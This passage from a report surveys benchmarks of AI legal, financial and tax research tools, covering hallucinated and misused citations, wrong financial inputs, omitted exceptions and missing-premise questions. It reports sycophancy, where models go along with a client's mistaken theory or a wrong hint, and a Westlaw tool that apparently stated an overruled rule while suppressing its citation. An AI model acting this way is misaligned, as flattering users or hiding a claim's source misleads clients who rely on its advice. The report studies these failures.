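| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the overall hallucination rates gives the percentage of all answers affected by each kind of error. Poor search contributed to errors in about 8% of Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of Westlaw answers, while reasoning errors affected about 5% of Lexis+ AI answers and 20% of Westlaw answers. Most of the gap in hallucination rates between the two products therefore came from how the model used the documents.

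Search often requires legal reasoning. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early, after a fatal plane crash. In response, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have recognised before searching that the real issue was negligence. Similar wording can also lead a search to the wrong source. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI based its answer on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

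Overruled law is also difficult for models because the text of a judgment does not change when a later court overrules it. To identify an overruled case, the model needs the later decision or a warning label from the publisher's editors. Software can filter out cases with such labels, but Magesh and colleagues found that the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then suppressed the citation because the case carried a red flag, which would have hidden the source of a claim that especially needed checking.

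Retrieval also can't ensure that a model reads a judgment correctly. A judgment sets out the facts, both sides' arguments and earlier rulings, often in the same kind of wording as the holding. A model can take a sentence from the right document and attribute it to the wrong speaker.

The tools handled false premises well, answering these questions more accurately than any other type. But there were only 22 such questions, and some of the premises were absurd. One question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. Mistakes by members of the public are usually more believable, such as a tenant asking in November 2026 how long a new section 21 notice gives them to leave. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* predicts that accepting a user's mistaken premise is probably the most likely error for people without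 lawyers, as well as the most worrying. The Stanford results do not show whether that prediction is right.

A model may also choose a wrong source when its search returns nothing suitable. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with short passages from US court opinions that cite a case. The model had to choose which of five holdings the opinion was citing the case for, or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative language models still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those items.

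Most of the six models were small and inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting ran at a low one, so stronger systems might do better. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, was more cautious. It chose a wrong holding only 30% of the time, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was available.

### AI research tools compared with lawyers

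An error rate is easier to interpret alongside the performance of people doing the same work. Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* legal research study compared four AI products with lawyers from a US firm on 200 questions from large law firms. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%.

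The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The three specialist legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, were about as accurate as ChatGPT, at roughly 80%, but scored six points higher on sources. ChatGPT beat them on sources only when a question needed very recent information, which it could find on the open web.

The lawyers still outscored the AI products on four of the ten question types. Vals AI says they had an advantage on questions that required context, a complex review of several jurisdictions or a judgement that combined different material. LawNext, a legal technology publication, gives as examples distinguishing similar precedents and reconciling conflicting authorities. One question asked about remedies under California law when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that this concerned securities and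 scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a question about real estate.

The AI products have higher averages partly because the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which often left out details that the marking scheme required. For example, the lawyers explained few of the exceptions when asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations, and so scored 18%. They nevertheless received fewer zeros than the AI products. Some of the AI zeros may be due to technical faults, which prevented any answer on seven occasions.

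All but one participant did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, and the average score on these was 14 points lower. Every participant struggled with the one question that covered all 50 states. Vals AI expects specialised software to do better on such multi-state surveys. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that Westlaw and Lexis+ AI both advertise tools for these surveys. Neither product was in the Vals study.

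According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to the Vals AI benchmark and did not say why. A third large provider, vLex, agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI let any company withdraw before publication, so the products in the published results may have been stronger as a group than those a lawyer would find on the market. It also told each product which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed a common source of error.

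The Vals results don't show that hallucinations have declined since the Stanford study, because Vals could award points to answers that Magesh and colleagues would have counted as hallucinations. An answer with minor factual errors could earn two of the three accuracy points, and one with some irrelevant citations could earn a point for its sources.

### From invented sources to misused ones

Tests published in 2026 suggest that strong models now rarely invent legislation but still often cite the wrong provision. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without web access or retrieval. For 350 of the questions that required written answers, it examined every numbered law, article or ruling the models cited. Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% referred to a real source that did not support the claim,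 and 1.6% referred to a source that does not exist.

A language model did this classification, but legal experts confirmed its judgement about whether an answer contained a faulty citation in 91% of the cases they checked. Accuracy also varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4 was correct 90.3% of the time, and the weakest model, Nemotron 49B, only 23.1%. Even GPT-5.4's citations still need checking, because if errors were independent, an answer with five citations would have all of them right about 60% of the time.

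The models had most difficulty with exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 law on conciliation contained a rule. How well an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Asking a second model may not help much either, because on multiple-choice questions, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

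Results from Thailand also show that the leading models rarely invent legislation. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked whether the sections that 33 models cited from memory exist. Thirteen proprietary models invented almost none, while some small open models invented up to about 24%. The check covered only existence, so a real but irrelevant section still passed.

Case law appears to be harder to recall than a country's main statutes, probably because the statutes appear repeatedly in training data while most court decisions attract little discussion. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying US case citations without access to sources, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific but wrong or barely related authority more than 94% of the time.

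Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or had mismatched names. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

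The evidence so far most plausibly means that models invent sources less often but misuse real ones as often as before, so misuse makes up a larger share of their errors. These results don't establish that misuse has become more frequent, because Liu and colleagues did not count it and the Colombian study tested its models only once.

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court matters involving AI hallucinations, which has separate categories for fabricated, misrepresented and outdated authorities. Demir counted 2,203 matters in it, 933 of which cited a real authority for something it does not support. Many matters involve both fabricated and misrepresented authorities. The true share with misrepresented authorities may be higher, because somebody has to read the cited case to notice the error.

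A database search will expose most invented cases in seconds. Misuse of a real case is harder to detect, even for a model that has the cited text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) found that models caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of court-opinion citations that gave the right case but the wrong page. The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the right topic.

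## Errors in finding and calculating financial figures

Assistants can misuse financial figures much as they misuse court decisions. A number may come from an official filing but be for the wrong company or year, or use a different definition from the one the user asked about. The conclusion can then be wrong even if the assistant calculates correctly.

### A loan covenant, step by step

Suppose a finance director asks an assistant whether the company is complying with its loan agreement. A covenant in the agreement, which is a condition the borrower must keep meeting, limits net debt to 3.75 times EBITDA over the past twelve months. Net debt is borrowings minus cash. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are charges that spread the cost of assets over several years. A breach may allow the lender to demand early repayment.

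The company owes $470 million and has $50 million in cash, so its net debt is $420 million. Its EBITDA for the past twelve months is $120 million. The ratio of net debt to EBITDA is therefore 3.5, and the company complies. If the assistant uses the previous financial year's EBITDA of $105 million instead, the ratio is 4.0 and the company appears to be in breach.

This is an easy mistake to make, because the 105 appears in the annual report and the 120 may not appear anywhere. The analyst has to assemble it from three figures. If the company earned 50 in the first half of last year and 65 in the first half of this year, then

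trailing EBITDA = 105 + 65 − 50 = 120

A search for the company's EBITDA would probably find the 105 first.

The ratio reaches the limit when EBITDA is 112, so understating EBITDA by more than 6.7% makes compliance look like a breach. The table shows one possible mistake at each step, with everything else correct.

| Step | Mistake | Ratio | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the company | Uses the parent company's own EBITDA of 100, without its subsidiaries | 420/100 = 4.20 | Breach |
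| Identify the period | Uses the previous financial year's EBITDA of 105 | 420/105 = 4.00 | Breach |
| Find the figure | Uses total debt and forgets to subtract cash | 470/120 = 3.92 | Breach |
| Fix the unit | Takes EBITDA in euros (109) and debt in dollars | 420/109 = 3.85 | Breach |
| Fix the definition | Adds back 15 of costs that the loan agreement does not allow | 420/135 = 3.11 | Complies |
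| Choose the convention | Multiplies the latest quarter's EBITDA of 36 by four | 420/144 = 2.92 | Complies |
| Conclude | Compares the ratio with a limit of 3.25 from another clause | 420/120 = 3.50 | Breach |

The mistakes about definition and convention lead to the right conclusion here by chance, but they could hide a real breach in another case. If the company's true EBITDA were 105, adding back the same 15 would raise it to 120 and give a falsely reassuring ratio of 3.5.

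A model could also plausibly choose the wrong limit from a contract. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests models on credit agreements, which often run to more than 200 pages. One question asks for the leverage limit that applies to unlimited investments and restricted payments, such as dividends. The answer is 3.25, but a long agreement can contain several similar tables, and only one has the correct figure. Another question asks whether an agreement defines or adjusts EBITDA in an unusual way, which a model could not learn from the company's accounts alone.

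Claude Opus 5 had the best CorpFin score, 73.2%, in August 2026. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on CorpFin because scores had levelled off. Some questions require an opinion about market standards, so part of the gap to 100% may reflect disagreement with the experts who wrote the answers.

### Periods, units and definitions in company filings

Some questions about company filings need little judgement. One question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* is how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert found the table of share purchases in each year's annual report, added up the figures for October to December and calculated the change. The total fell by 79%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827, and the agent in the published example got this right.

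A change of unit could make even this calculation wrong. If a company splits each share into ten, later filings may restate the old share counts. An assistant that compared the restated 2024 figure, 11,658,270, with the original 2023 figure, 5,477,608, would report a rise of 113%.

Choosing the right definition is harder, because several figures for the same company and year can all be legitimate. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 research tasks collected from 52 finance professionals. One concerns the 2024 operating profit of the software company Dayforce, which was $104.1 million under US accounting rules. Management's adjusted figure was $410.5 million, mainly because management added back $156.6 million of share-based pay and $120.0 million of amortisation. The user asks whether the adjusted figure is too high if spending on software development counts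 as a real cost.

Dayforce records some of that spending as an asset, so it does not reduce profit immediately. Amortisation would normally reduce profit later, but the adjusted figure excludes that charge too, so the spending never reduces adjusted profit. Subtracting the $90.1 million that Dayforce spent gives $320.4 million, a third figure for the same year's operating profit. If an assistant reported any of the three without saying how it defined profit, the reader could not tell whether it had answered the question.

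Small differences in an input can also reverse a result. Another task asks how fast the recurring revenue of Udemy's business division would grow over a year under certain assumptions. Revenue starts at $527.2 million, existing customers keep spending 97% of what they spend now, and new customers add $25 million:

growth = 0.97 − 1 + 25/527.2 = 1.74%

The question calls for the retention rate for large customers, which is 97%. At 95%, revenue would shrink by 0.26%.

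Wang and colleagues mark each step separately. An agent with the wrong retention rate would earn points for Udemy's starting revenue and for the formulas, but lose points for every later figure that depends on the rate. Calculation criteria carry 63.2% of the points across the benchmark, and criteria about definitions carry 5.8%. These shares understate the importance of definitions, since an agent that gets one definition wrong can also lose most of the calculation points.

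The best of the ten agents earned 58.8% of the points. Much of the difference between models arose before they had set up the calculation correctly, which suggests that strong agents differ from weak ones more in getting the inputs right than in doing the arithmetic. The task writers tested their questions on leading agents and chose difficult ones, much as the APEX-Agents experts did.

### Results on Finance Agent v2

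Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* contains 927 questions about public companies, written to require the depth expected of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Agents can search filings and the web, read documents, look up share prices and use a calculator. Vals AI bases its published scores on 450 private questions, with three runs for each model.

Every question has a list of weighted checks. Some are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer gets the weighted share of the checks it passes. Vals AI calls this score partial credit. The stricter all-pass score counts only answers that pass every check.

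For example, a marking scheme for the covenant question might have three checks: the ratio of 3.5 (a dealbreaker with a weight of 3), the limit of 3.75 (weight 1) and the amount by which earnings could fall before a breach (weight 1). An answer that omitted the last point would score 80% under partial credit and zero under all-pass. An answer that used the previous year's EBITDA would score zero under both, even if it quoted the limit correctly.

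On the Finance Agent v2 benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest partial-credit score on 9 June 2026, at 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 56.3%. No model passed every check on more than 46% of questions. By 17 October the best partial-credit score was 65.4%, according to *Finance Agent v2*, a page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The page credits Vals AI with the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 64.4% on version 1.1 in May is not comparable with these scores, because version 2 replaced the easier retrieval categories and set stricter limits on rounding errors.

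The overall score conceals large differences between the nine categories. These were the best results in June:

| Categories | Typical work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis; general quantitative; general qualitative | Compare results with forecasts, calculate ratios, summarise filings | Above 70% |
| Disclosure analysis; market analysis | Track changes in how a company reports, relate share prices to news | Mid-60s |
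| Adjustments; comparables | Reconcile different profit measures, put several companies on the same basis | 45–50% |
| Precedents; financial modelling | Analyse prices paid in past takeovers, build valuations with many linked steps | Up to 23% |

Scores are lowest where the agent has to know an industry convention or carry figures through a long calculation. To analyse past takeovers, it must work out the price of each company as a multiple of EBITDA, and the way to calculate EBITDA varies by industry. Analysts of oil and gas companies, for example, may add back exploration costs. An agent that used the reported figure from the right filing would still get the wrong multiple. The rise in the overall score since June does not show whether these two categories have improved.

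Some financial modelling answers fail by a small margin. Vals AI reports that GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns to build a valuation that Claude Opus 4.7 completed in 12. Nano's figures were close to the expected ones, but not close enough to earn credit. Whether such a difference matters depends on the decision. A valuation that is 1% too high may not change an investor's mind, but the same error could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a company has breached a covenant.

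Some of the marking is also open to dispute. One question asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care, and the correct answer under the marking scheme was "no" for both years. The agent replied that Centene as a whole was above the minimum, at 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025. It added that the rules apply to individual plans in each state, and that a subsidiary had to distribute $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. It scored 60 because it did not give a plain "no" for either year. The disagreement is about which entity the question refers to, and a client might well have found the agent's answer more useful.

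### Spreadsheets with correct formulas and wrong values

Much financial work produces spreadsheets that other people will reuse. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests agents on building complete workbooks that would each take an expert at least five hours. An expert first builds a correct version of each workbook. In one mode, the agent fills in a copy of this version with the formulas and values removed, and its score is the share of graded cells that match the original. In the other mode, the agent starts from scratch, and a language model checks the numbers, formulas and presentation.

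When building workbooks from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% of the formula checks and 61% of the number checks. Claude Fable 5.1, which led with 76.7% overall on 20 October 2026, passed 89% and 64% respectively. It took about half an hour and cost $15.93 per task.

The gap exists because a formula passes if it refers to the right cells, whatever those cells contain. Suppose the covenant workbook has net debt in cell B4, EBITDA in B7 and the formula =B4/B7 in B9. The formula is correct whether B7 contains 120 or 105. A reviewer who clicks on B9 will see a sensible formula and a ratio of 4.0. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to trace B7 to the company's filings.

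If ten spreadsheet cells depend on one wrong input, all ten may show wrong values even though their formulas pass. A few bad inputs could therefore explain most of the agent's failures behind a 64% pass rate on numbers. This is little help to the user, because the figure that matters most is usually calculated last and can be wrong because of any earlier input.

The results by type of workbook fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where an error usually stays in one place. It scored 70% on both leveraged buyout models, which analyze company purchases financed largely with debt, and discounted cash flow models, which value a company by converting its future cash flows into today's money. Both types of model consist of long chains of linked calculations.

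Discounted cash flow models can also magnify an error. They often estimate the value of all cash flows after the forecast period as

V = C / (r − g)

where C is the next year's cash flow, r is the discount rate and g is the long-term growth rate. With C at 10, r at 9% and g at 2%, the value is 142.9. If the agent enters 3% for growth, the value rises to 166.7, an increase of 17% from a change of one percentage point in a single cell.

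An agent could also make the opposite mistake and enter a correct value without a working formula. If it typed 3.5 into B9, the value would be right only until someone changed the EBITDA figure. Some benchmark tasks guard against this by requiring the workbook to switch between optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

Claude Haiku 5.5 had the highest pass rate on number checks, at 69%, and passed more than 80% of the formula and presentation checks. Its overall score for building workbooks from scratch was lower than any of these, at 53.5%, so the separate figures for numbers and formulas may leave out some failed workbooks. Vals AI advises readers to treat high scores as a sign of substantial but incomplete work that is not ready for a client.

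### Calculation and omission in tax work

Calculating tax means applying legal rules to figures. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested whether models could prepare a US personal tax return when given all the necessary information. It concluded that the calculation still needed conventional tax software, which follows fixed rules and gives the same result every time.

A year later, agents with a calculator did better on figures than on other parts of tax research. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, published in September 2026, has 193 private test questions, mostly about US corporate tax. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.0% on numbers and calculations but 73.2% on forms and filings. The best score on disputes and precedence, which includes deciding which rulings apply, was GLM 5.3's 71.1%. The questions are narrower than the task in *TaxCalcBench*, so these results don't show that models can now prepare whole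 tax returns reliably.

The scoring formula also takes account of sources:

task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

Citation quality is the share of cited sources that lead to a real, authoritative document. An answer with a rubric score of 80% and half its citations valid would get 68% overall. This score penalises invented sources, but not real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for.

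Fable 5.1 had the best overall score, 77.6%, but passed every check on only 49.2% of the questions. On *TaxEval*, an older Vals AI set of tax questions and answers, the best score was 80.4% before Vals AI stopped testing new models on it.

Omissions probably explain much of the gap between partial scores and fully correct answers. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers on Tax Agent Bench, averaging 956 words, and had the lowest rate of fully correct answers, 20.7%. But the experts' reference answers satisfied every check in an average of 601 words, so longer answers aren't in themselves the solution.

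One sample question compares the tax credits that New York and California give to a partner in a business that has paid state income tax on the partner's behalf. If the credit exceeds the partner's own tax bill, New York refunds the difference, while California lets the partner carry it forward for up to five years. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on this question. Eleven of them failed the same compulsory check, on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. The question did not mention that situation. A partner in a single business could rely on an answer that left it out, but a partner in several might need it.

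## Conclusions reached with missing facts, rules or exceptions

An answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because it omits something that would change the conclusion. It may leave out a fact about the user, one element of a legal test, an exception, a deadline or a tax consequence. Akyürek and colleagues reported that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete reasoning. An omission does more harm when the missing piece would have reversed the conclusion, and checking each sentence of the answer will not reveal what is missing.

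### An omitted exception and an unasked question

Suppose another tenant in England receives a section 8 notice on 10 November 2026. The landlord lives in another town, wants to sell the house and gives the tenant until 12 March 2027 to leave. The tenant asks an assistant whether the notice is valid. The assistant correctly replies that an intended sale is a legal ground for eviction and requires four months' notice. It concludes that the notice is valid.

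But the tenancy began on 1 August 2026, and a landlord cannot use the sale ground in the first twelve months. The tenancy will be only seven months old when the notice runs out, so the notice fails. The tenant didn't mention the start date because nothing suggested that it mattered. Whether a housing adviser asks for it depends on whether they remember the twelve-month limit.

Because most legal rules have exceptions, one more true fact can overturn a legal conclusion. This does not happen in mathematics, where the conclusion of a valid proof still holds after a true premise is added.

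Financial advice can fail in the same way. Take the saver aged 60 who has $400,000 and wants to spend $24,000 a year, and who now asks whether the money will last until 80. At a return of 3% above inflation the savings last 23.4 years, so the assistant answers yes. It did not ask what kind of account holds the money. In many US retirement accounts, withdrawals count as taxable income. If tax takes 15% of each withdrawal, the saver must withdraw 24,000/0.85 = $28,235 a year to have $24,000 to spend, and the money lasts

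n = −ln(1 − 0.03 × 400,000/28,235) / ln(1.03) = 18.7 years

The savings run out at 78, and the answer is no. Any tax rate above about 10.7% would reverse it.

### What users leave out, and how models respond

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much people without legal training omit. They gave 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, two minutes to read about a real Chinese civil case. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the claimant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute, while the others included 68.1% in accounts that were almost as long.

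The study is small, and people may remember their own disputes better than a case they have just read. But the result agrees with an earlier experiment described in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. When members of the public and lawyers drafted court claims from the same facts, the public reported the legally relevant details less effectively.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also gave three advanced models accounts that lacked essential details. The models told the user about the missing information in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. In 34.4% to 41.3% of cases they went straight to predicting the verdict, and in another 19.7% to 32.0% they gave general advice without discussing how the missing details might matter.

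In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in finance. They collected 1,178 questions in the style of English investment exams and Chinese accountancy exams, then wrote 842 versions that each lacked a premise needed to reach a single answer. The missing premise might be the accounting standard, the valuation method or an assumption about interest rates.

One original question states that the yield on a government bond will fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The revised version leaves out the figure and asks how far the yield will fall. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 with a stated confidence of 85. Its explanation was that 10 or 20 would not be enough and 30 would be too much, although the question doesn't contain enough information to rule out any of them.

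The answer key still counted 25 as correct, so a high score on the revised questions doesn't show that a model detected the missing premise. The English scores of all five general-purpose models rose by 8 to 13 points when premises were missing, although Dai and colleagues describe consistent drops in performance. A more informative test replaced the expected answer with "none of the above". On average, the same five models chose that option in 65.5% of the English questions and 39.6% of the Chinese ones.

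A model can also choose "none of the above" without understanding why, so Dai and colleagues checked whether the explanations of eight open models identified the missing premise. On the English questions, GPT-OSS-120B chose the right option 89.1% of the time but identified the premise only 20.7% of the time. Fin-R1-7B, a small model trained for financial reasoning, had the highest explanation score, 42.5%. The explanation scores are probably more reliable than the answer scores, because several models have answer scores that are identical to two decimal places with and without the "none of the above" option, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The general-purpose models in the study are also old, and the explanation scores do not cover them.

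### Why models answer anyway

Dai and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for producing a response but not for recognising that a question has no answer. This explanation fits the evidence that raters prefer confident answers and that tests give no credit for "I don't know", but RealFin could not test it because it did not train any models.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites more direct evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them 24% worse on average at abstaining. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote long, repetitive chains of thought about questions with a missing premise and did not identify the gap. These results show that training can affect abstention, but they don't establish that a preference for complete-looking answers is the reason.

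Models behave very differently when their instructions offer a choice between asking and answering. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FinRiskAtlas*, using 104 completed financial risk reviews from a company's records. They reconstructed 680 moments in these reviews. At 583 of them, the reviewer had asked for more evidence, such as documents showing who ultimately owns a party to a transaction. At the other 97, the reviewer had proceeded with what was in the file. Each model saw only what the reviewer had seen at that moment and had to make the same choice.

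Most of the models asked too readily. They agreed with reviewers far more often when the reviewers had asked than when they had proceeded, with a median gap of 46 percentage points. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that models tended to ask too much when prompted to request missing details. The models' silence in the first LexPilot test therefore seems to be largely a default that better instructions can change. This is an inference from different tasks and models, and neither study tested it directly.

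### Asking for the right fact

A question helps only if it recovers the fact that matters. Zhong and colleagues had experts use evidence that arrived later in each review to establish what had been missing. Their main score multiplies two rates:

share of needed requests made × share of those requests aimed at a real gap

The score multiplies how often a model asked where reviewers had asked by the share of those requests that were well aimed. Ling-2.6-1T scored highest, at 79.7% (0.966 × 0.826). Qwen3.7-Max aimed its requests better, at 87.7%, but asked at only 57.8% of the points where reviewers had asked, and therefore scored 50.7%. The score covers only those points, so it doesn't penalise a model for also asking when it should proceed, although unnecessary questions would waste a client's time.

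LexPilot measures the effect of questions on the final conclusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues built two versions of a consultation from each of 432 Chinese court judgments, one complete and one without the facts that decided the dispute. Models predicted whether the court had upheld, partly upheld or dismissed each claim. When they asked questions, another model played the client. The score is a weighted version of the kappa statistic:

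κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/4

Here i and j number the three outcomes in order, O is how often each combination of prediction and judgment occurred, and E is how often it would occur by chance. Confusing "upheld" with "dismissed" counts four times as much as an error of one step. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | No questions | Questions that missed the key facts | Model's own questions | Questions that recovered the key facts | Complete account |
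|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

By asking questions, the models closed 26% to 40% of the gap between predictions made from an incomplete account and those made from a complete one. Badly aimed questions made the predictions worse than if the models had asked nothing, perhaps because a longer conversation makes an incomplete account look complete.

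When the instructions required a question, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one relevant, answerable question within two attempts in 74% of the consultations. All three models in the table had the most trouble when the missing facts concerned an amount of money. *PLawBench* (2026), another legal test, deducts points in non-emergency cases when questions about the user's safety or feelings displace questions about contracts, payments and messages.

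LexPilot's consultations are synthetic, and the simulated clients in its main test cooperated fully. Real users may give vague answers or stop replying, so the gains from asking them questions could be smaller.

### Following the client's account

Clients also bring their own theory of the case. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models examine that theory or build on it. Legal experts took 461 disputes from Chinese and US court opinions and separated what the client believed from what the court found. A simulated client had access only to the beliefs. Each of 26 models could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo.

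GPT-5.5 did best. It covered 83.7% of the facts, but asked only 57.6% of the questions the experts considered necessary and dealt with 54.1% of the legal points the memo needed. Newer models have since appeared, so the best assistants can probably do better now.

In one case, the client believed that an employer had underpaid wages by withholding performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts in its memo but dealt correctly with only 10%, and with none of the required legal points. Every claim in the memo had support in the conversation, so a reviewer comparing the two would have found nothing false. But the model had accepted the underpayment theory without first checking whether a contract or policy promised the bonus, or whether the payslip entry was a commitment to pay.

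Zhang, Shi and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user. But a model that lacked the relevant employment law could have written the same memo. To isolate sycophancy, an experiment has to change only the user's stated opinion. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) did this with 500 maths problems. Adding a confident but wrong hint from the user lowered the accuracy of five older models by 4.0 to 8.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.4% to about 95%. This shows that sycophancy causes errors in mathematics, and it plausibly does so in legal consultations too.

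In DLawBench, the same client beliefs worsened results much more when the simulated client was deferential or reluctant to elaborate than when the client challenged the model. People who are unsure of themselves may therefore get the least complete advice, though the study did not include real clients.

### Household financial advice

Incomplete advice can still be better than what people would otherwise do. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues examined this in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) by having about 1,000 US adults each write three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending and one asking for advice on investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey gives a question about where to invest $50 and then $25 a month as a typical prompt. A planner would want to know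 at least whether this person had debts and when they would need the money.

The researchers, from MIT and Stanford, then simulated 1,000 people starting at age 22. Each year, the simulation matched each person with a prompt from a participant of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in the prompt with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gave advice in at most 200 words, and a second model converted the advice into dollar amounts. The simulated person followed the advice exactly, experienced random changes in income, employment and investment returns, and asked again the next year.

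Following the advice would bring most people closer to what economists recommend:

| | Participants' actual behaviour | Following the advice every year |
|---|---|---|
| Own any shares or share funds | About two thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of wealth in equities | Around 30% | Around 65%, declining after age 45 |
| Have less than $10,000 in savings | More than 20% of every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

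The simulated people typically had more than $1 million by retirement and kept most of their risky investments in diversified funds. The model also raised subjects that users had overlooked. Only 6% of participants mentioned keeping money readily available, but 84% of the answers did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. The advice also responded sensibly to circumstances. The recommended savings rate was about 10 percentage points lower when a prompt mentioned financial hardship, and about 4 points higher when one mentioned inflation or a possible recession.

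The weaknesses appear in the comparison with a life-cycle model, in which a household chooses its spending c in each year t to maximise the expected value of

Σ βᵗ cₜ^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The patience parameter β that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034, which would mean valuing spending next year 3.4% more than the same spending now. People normally prefer to spend sooner, so the advice implies saving too much in working life and spending too little in retirement. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. When a job loss halved a person's income, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half, even if the person had enough savings to avoid this. It also rarely recommended rebalancing, so the mix of investments drifted with the market.

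The researchers corrected some of these faults by writing a prompt with complete financial details, assumptions about returns and taxes, and an instruction to act as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. The best-fitting β fell to 0.99, and people who lost their jobs drew more on their savings. The prompt did not improve rebalancing.

Missing figures explain only a small part of the difference. In a separate test, Choukhmane and colleagues added each person's full financial details to the ordinary prompts. The response to job loss barely changed, and 92.4% of withdrawals were still 4% or less. The content and framing of the researchers' prompt explained more of the difference. GPT-5.2 could give better spending advice, but only to someone who already knew what good planning involves.

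The wording of a prompt also reflects who wrote it. Advice based on the prompts of people with lower financial literacy led to about $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60. For people who had never used AI for financial advice, the shortfall was about $100,000 (5.7%). Women's prompts led to about $60,000 less than men's, mainly because the model recommended fewer shares. Most of the difference in recommended shares came from what women and men wrote, but the model also recommended fewer shares when an identical prompt was labelled as a woman's.

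The study doesn't show how clarifying questions would have changed the advice, because the model had to answer in one short reply. It also doesn't show how many people would follow the advice. People would get the gains in the table only if they followed it every year, and a single year of advice raised the average share of wealth in equities by only about 5 percentage points.

### What a professional interview adds

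Clients also give human advisers incomplete information. Even the law students in the LexPilot experiment left out 13% of the important details, and lawyers and planners can fail to ask for what is missing. The main LexPilot and DLawBench results don't include human lawyers interviewing the same clients, so they don't show how much better a professional would do.

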